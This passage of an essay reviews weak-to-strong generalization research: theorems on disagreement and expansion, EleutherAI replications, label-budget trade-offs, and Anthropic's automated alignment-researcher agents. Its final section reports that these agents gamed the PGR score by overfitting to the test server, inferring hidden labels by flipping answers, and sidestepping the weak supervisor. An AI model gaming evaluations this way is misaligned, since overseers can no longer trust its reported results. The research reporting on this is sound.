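Disagreement is not valuable in itself. A student that could only answer 0 to every question would disagree with almost any supervisor and learn nothing. The theorem doesn't apply to that student because it can't represent the truth. A student that can represent both the truth and all the supervisor's errors can match the labels perfectly, so the disagreement falls to zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain.

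Researchers can measure disagreement without the correct labels that PGR requires. If the assumptions hold, researchers could therefore estimate the gain even on a task nobody can judge, although the assumptions would be hard to check there. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the disagreement. Burns and colleagues had already noticed that student models that disagreed more with their supervisors improved more.

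Charikar and colleagues used standard geometry and linked their result to theories about disagreement between classifiers that go back to at least 2001. Their work is better evidence for the modest claim than for the strong one. The OpenAI experiment raised a question precise enough to answer with a theorem, but the question was how to explain the students' gains.

### Errors surrounded by correct labels

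Lang and colleagues explained the effect with expansion, the assumption about similar examples in Wei and colleagues' theory of self-training. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 positive film reviews and wrongly marks 200 as negative. Expansion might then mean that any 100 of the mislabeled reviews together have at least 400 of the 800 correctly labeled ones as close neighbours.

If a student copies the supervisor's mistake of calling 100 reviews negative and gives similar reviews the same answer, it will match those 100 wrong labels but contradict at least 400 correct ones. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore pushes the student towards the true answer, even for the reviews with wrong labels.

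Earlier results of this kind required the student to give all similar examples the same answer. Lang and colleagues required this only for most examples and most of their neighbours. They also showed how to check expansion on a limited sample, and found some evidence for it in a small set of experiments. Their theorem includes Blum and Mitchell's 1998 co-training result as a special case.

They also covered examples that the supervisor leaves unlabeled. For example, two rules might label documents containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and ignore the rest. A simple classifier that counts words can match the rules perfectly by looking for these two words, but it can only guess on other documents. A classifier trained on a pretrained language model's representations does better than the rules where they apply and reasonably well elsewhere. Both classifiers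 learn from the same labels, so the difference in performance comes from the student.

The existing theory of weak supervision did not predict this because it did not account for the student's properties. Lang and colleagues applied one earlier bound to the two rules. If the rules are wrong on 20% of the documents they label, the bound guarantees only that the student is wrong on at most 64% of those documents, and it counts every unlabeled document as an error. The bound allows for a student that beats its supervisor but gives no reason to expect one.

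Theories of noisy labels were not much more useful. Burns and colleagues had described a weak supervisor's errors as instance-dependent, but Lang and colleagues questioned whether even this fit, because a fixed supervisor's errors are not random. So the explanation came largely from semi-supervised learning, but nobody could have looked it up in 2023.

### When plain training fails

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, were much less optimistic about training directly on weak labels. In their model, a strong language model contains many "concepts", such as different personas, and the weak supervisor shows which one to use but carries it out badly. A student that fits the labels closely learns the right concept along with the supervisor's errors. Keeping the student close to its original state reduces those errors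 but also preserves its tendency to use the wrong concept. Somerstep and colleagues proved that no balance between fitting the labels and staying close to the original model eliminates both problems. The student could still beat its supervisor, but this result limits how good it can get.

Their remedy is to have the strong model rewrite the labels, then train the student on the improved answers. In one example, they told Falcon 7B, a small language model, to answer questions like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne. Given other pirate answers from Falcon in its prompt, GPT-3.5 copied the style but correctly named Paul Newman. When they instead fine-tuned GPT-3.5 directly on Falcon's answers and asked it for words that rhyme with "instruct", it replied in pirate speech without giving any rhymes, though it could do this easily before fine-tuning.

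This result is compatible with Charikar and colleagues' result, though it seems to contradict it. In the model Somerstep and colleagues use, the student can represent the supervisor's wrong function exactly, so a perfect fit leaves no disagreement and therefore no gain. Rewriting the labels limits them to answers the strong model might already give. If those answers include the truth but exclude most of the supervisor's errors, the geometric argument applies again. The theories differ mainly in their assumptions about which errors a student can learn.

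That makes the 2023 findings more important. Theory could not have predicted that GPT-4 would outperform a much smaller supervisor after ordinary fine-tuning, because the result depends on what GPT-4 learns easily. The OpenAI researchers had to run the experiment to find out, which counts against the claim that only its design was new.

### Does the student have to be pretrained?

Burns and colleagues had pointed to pretraining as a difference between their students and most earlier ones. But Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that a student can outperform its teacher without pretraining, just because the student is larger. They studied random feature networks, which have two layers: the first keeps its random initial weights, and training changes only the second.

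Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated how large the gain can be. Their supervisor is trained ideally on correct labels but has a limited number of neurons, so all its errors come from its size. The student is infinitely wide, starts from zero and learns only from the supervisor's predictions. If training stops at the right time and the target has a single level of complexity, the student's error is roughly proportional to the square of the supervisor's. An error of 0.01, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, would fall to around 0.0001. Oliveira and Paquette also proved that in their model no stopping time can bring the student's error below that square.

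The student improves because it learns simpler patterns first. If the target is simple, the student learns it from the supervisor's labels before it learns the more complicated patterns that contain many of the supervisor's errors. If training continues indefinitely, it learns those too and ends up as a copy of the supervisor. The best stopping time depends on how complex the target is and how large the supervisor's error is. If the target combines simple and complex patterns, one part may need more training than is best for the other, which can reduce the gain. The sharp result relies on an unproved assumption that the network's random features behave like Gaussian ones, although simulations matched the formulas closely.

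Similar results exist for other simple models. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that early stopping can produce the effect when data are plentiful, and notes that it isn't always necessary when data are limited. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression*, presented in 2026, shows by calculation that training on a weak supervisor's labels can change how quickly error falls with scale.

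Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took the opposite side for language models. They fine-tuned 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B on labels from models with about a billion parameters. The task was reward modeling, with one dataset about helpful replies and another about harmless ones. At roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the student did no better than its supervisor. At later checkpoints, its accuracy gradually improved, then levelled off and fluctuated.

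The researchers trained only a linear classifier on each frozen checkpoint. A checkpoint with almost no pretraining has few useful features, so its classifier would probably do badly even with correct labels. Their theory has the same limitation. They proved that on certain hard tasks, a student starting from random weights fails to learn even from correct labels with the amount of data they allow. These results show that pretraining makes the student strong, but not that a strong student needs pretraining to improve on weak labels.

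Yao and colleagues see no contradiction with the theoretical work, and argue only that pretraining is necessary in practice for language models. In their experiments, the accuracy of a simple probe on the pretrained model's activations predicted later success well, and better than pretraining loss did. This fits the elicitation explanation, because a probe measures how easily the relevant information can be read from the model before it is trained on weak labels.

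These results make the pretrained student less important to the question of novelty, because COSINE also had one and the effect can appear in networks without any pretraining. Any claim to a new finding therefore has to depend on the scale of the experiment and the wide range of models and tasks.

### Repeating the experiment with other models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with openly available models. The group used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, to supervise Llama 3 8B, a larger one from Meta. It tested them on 25 language datasets, including the 22 from the OpenAI paper. On four of them, all the models were almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. On the other 21, the PGR was above zero.

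The methods for increasing the effect were much less successful. The confidence loss from the OpenAI paper did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the gains were so uneven that EleutherAI's statistical tests gave only weak evidence of a typical benefit. This is consistent with the original results, since Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit from the loss with models of this size.

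EleutherAI also tried:

- having the student relabel its own training data and training a fresh copy on the new labels
- penalizing uncertain predictions
- training only on examples where the student was still unsure
- using simple classifiers on the student's activations to correct the labels or remove suspicious ones

None of these methods consistently helped, and the experiments with simple classifiers did badly on many datasets. Several of the methods are variations on self-training, entropy minimization and data cleaning, which come from older research on poor labels. EleutherAI suggested that plain training might already bring out nearly everything the student knew about these tasks.

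This is evidence that the basic finding holds for models from other developers, and it is another reason to reject the strong claim. It also supports part of the modest claim, since the design and the basic result carried over to new models more reliably than the methods did. EleutherAI added that even when a student generalizes well, someone has to verify that it did, which requires a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision.

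### Paying for a few good labels

The basic experiment gives the student no correct labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked what a developer should do if good labels are expensive but available. They assumed that a good label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10, and looked for the most accurate student at each budget. These prices were fictitious, since the labels they had in mind would cost far more. Qwen-1.5 0.5B provided the weak labels for the student, Llama 3 8B.

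The student was trained first on weak labels and then on good ones. The table shows the student's average accuracy on three datasets, with and without two weakly labelled examples in each prompt, and the share of weak labels in the best mixture.

| Budget | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt (%) | Weak labels in the best mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70 | 75 | 100 |
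| $257 | 77 | 77 | 90 |
| $1,025 | 82 | 84 | 30 |
| $4,097 | 87 | 88 | 0 |

Mallen and Belrose found that buying only weak labels worked best with a small budget, and buying only good labels worked best with a large one. With budgets in between, a mixture did better than either alone, because the student had already learned most of what it could from the weak labels. Their costs included the labels they used to decide when to stop training, so they avoided the hidden use of correct labels that Zhu and colleagues had criticised in weak supervision.

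More capable students needed fewer good labels. On MMLU exam questions, 256 to 1,024 good labels elicited most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge but were not always enough for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after training on ten, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. OpenAI's earlier training may have made these questions unusually easy for it, so its result isn't directly comparable with the Llama results. But if the pattern holds, a few trustworthy labels could help the most capable models more than many weak labels.

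The ban on correct labels separates the weak-to-strong design from much of the earlier work on weak supervision. Researchers in that field often had some correctly labeled examples and little reason not to use them. Alignment researchers excluded them to imitate a task that nobody can judge, and Wentworth had wanted experts kept out of sandwiching for the same reason. The arrangement of labels and models resembles earlier machine-learning research, while the restriction on correct labels has a closer precedent in alignment. Neither part was entirely new, but Burns and colleagues combined them in a new way.

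### Giving the weak supervisor some help

Burns and colleagues saw weak-to-strong training and better oversight as complementary. Mallen and Belrose, who cite a 2023 piece by Radhakrishnan and others for that view, saw no need for a sharp distinction. They used "scalable oversight" in roughly its 2016 sense, as a way to reduce the cost of good supervision, and counted weak-to-strong generalization as part of it.

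*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an experiment that combines scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. For each science question and candidate answer in the SciQ dataset, one auxiliary model argues that the answer is correct and another argues that it is wrong. They respond to each other for several rounds. The weak supervisor reads their final explanations and labels the answer, and the strong student trains on these labels.

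Giving the supervisor help again reverses one of the changes that the OpenAI researchers had made to sandwiching. Small models still take the place of people, and the student can still improve on the labels it receives. But Elasky and colleagues found that such help may not work for every pair of models. If a supervisor repeats a persuasive but wrong argument, its labels may contain errors that are easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's own errors.

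A combined experiment needs at least one more comparison to show where an improvement comes from. A student trained on the assisted labels may do better because the labels are more accurate, because their remaining errors are harder to copy, or both. Researchers can separate these explanations by measuring the labels' accuracy and training another student on equally accurate labels with random errors, as Burns and colleagues did with unassisted supervisors.

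The design can therefore be used for more than its original purpose. Wen, Qiu and colleagues deliberately allowed methods that didn't rely on generalization in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. In one, they trained the strong model to write critiques that helped the weak model judge. This and three other established methods served as baselines for a much larger experiment at Anthropic, in which AI agents did the research.

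### AI agents that try to raise the PGR

Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision because it is an alignment problem with a numerical score. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, a place to run experiments and a forum for sharing results. Each agent started with a different, loosely described research direction. The agents devised their own methods and sent predictions to a remote server, which held the correct labels and returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

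The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, much like the reward-modeling task on which OpenAI's students had recovered little of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting the four established methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

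Several of the agents' methods used familiar ideas. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely the supervisor was to be wrong on each example, using features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agreed. It combined this estimate with the strong model's prediction to produce new labels, trained the student on them, and repeated the process. This is a method for instance-dependent label noise, adapted to a pretrained student. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, began with the kind of probe that Burns and others had trained without labels in 2022. It gave more weight to training examples where the probe agreed with the supervisor, then adjusted the model to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies were swapped.

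These scores are well above those of the human-tuned methods, but they don't show whether methods for noisy labels work better than methods designed for weak-to-strong training. The agents mixed both kinds, tried far more variations than the researchers had, and could check every attempt against the correct answers.

#### What the agents did to the score

The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they could use the test set to choose between methods. Some tried many random starting points, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one answer and seeing whether the PGR rose or fell. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented these tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours.

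On other tasks, the agents found ways to ignore the weak supervisor. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. In coding, they ran the programs to see whether they worked. According to Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified such entries. But because agents can find these shortcuts, a high PGR alone does not show that a student has learned to avoid a weak supervisor's mistakes. A researcher who tries many methods against the same answers can also get a misleadingly high PGR without meaning to cheat.

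The team also tried two of the agents' best methods on new tasks, adjusting only their settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the results worse in coding, probably because it relied heavily on the strong model's initial answers, which were less accurate there. These results are more convincing evidence than the score of 0.97, because the agents had developed the methods on a different task.

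The researchers then applied the method that estimates the supervisor's errors to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system. It improved the result by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They attributed the small gain to the simple way they had asked the model for its initial opinion, which gave too weak a signal for correcting labels. The announcement calls this the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. So nobody has shown how the highest-scoring method would perform at that scale.

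Wen and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from devising and testing methods to designing good evaluations. If agents can produce new methods for $22 an hour, an experiment that distinguishes good methods from bad ones becomes relatively more valuable. This is a good argument for the modest claim, because the weak-to-strong design gave the agents something to optimize. However, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both this project and the 2023 paper, so it isn't independent support. The agents' tricks also show that the design needs fresh test data and human inspection of the methods before its scores can be trusted.
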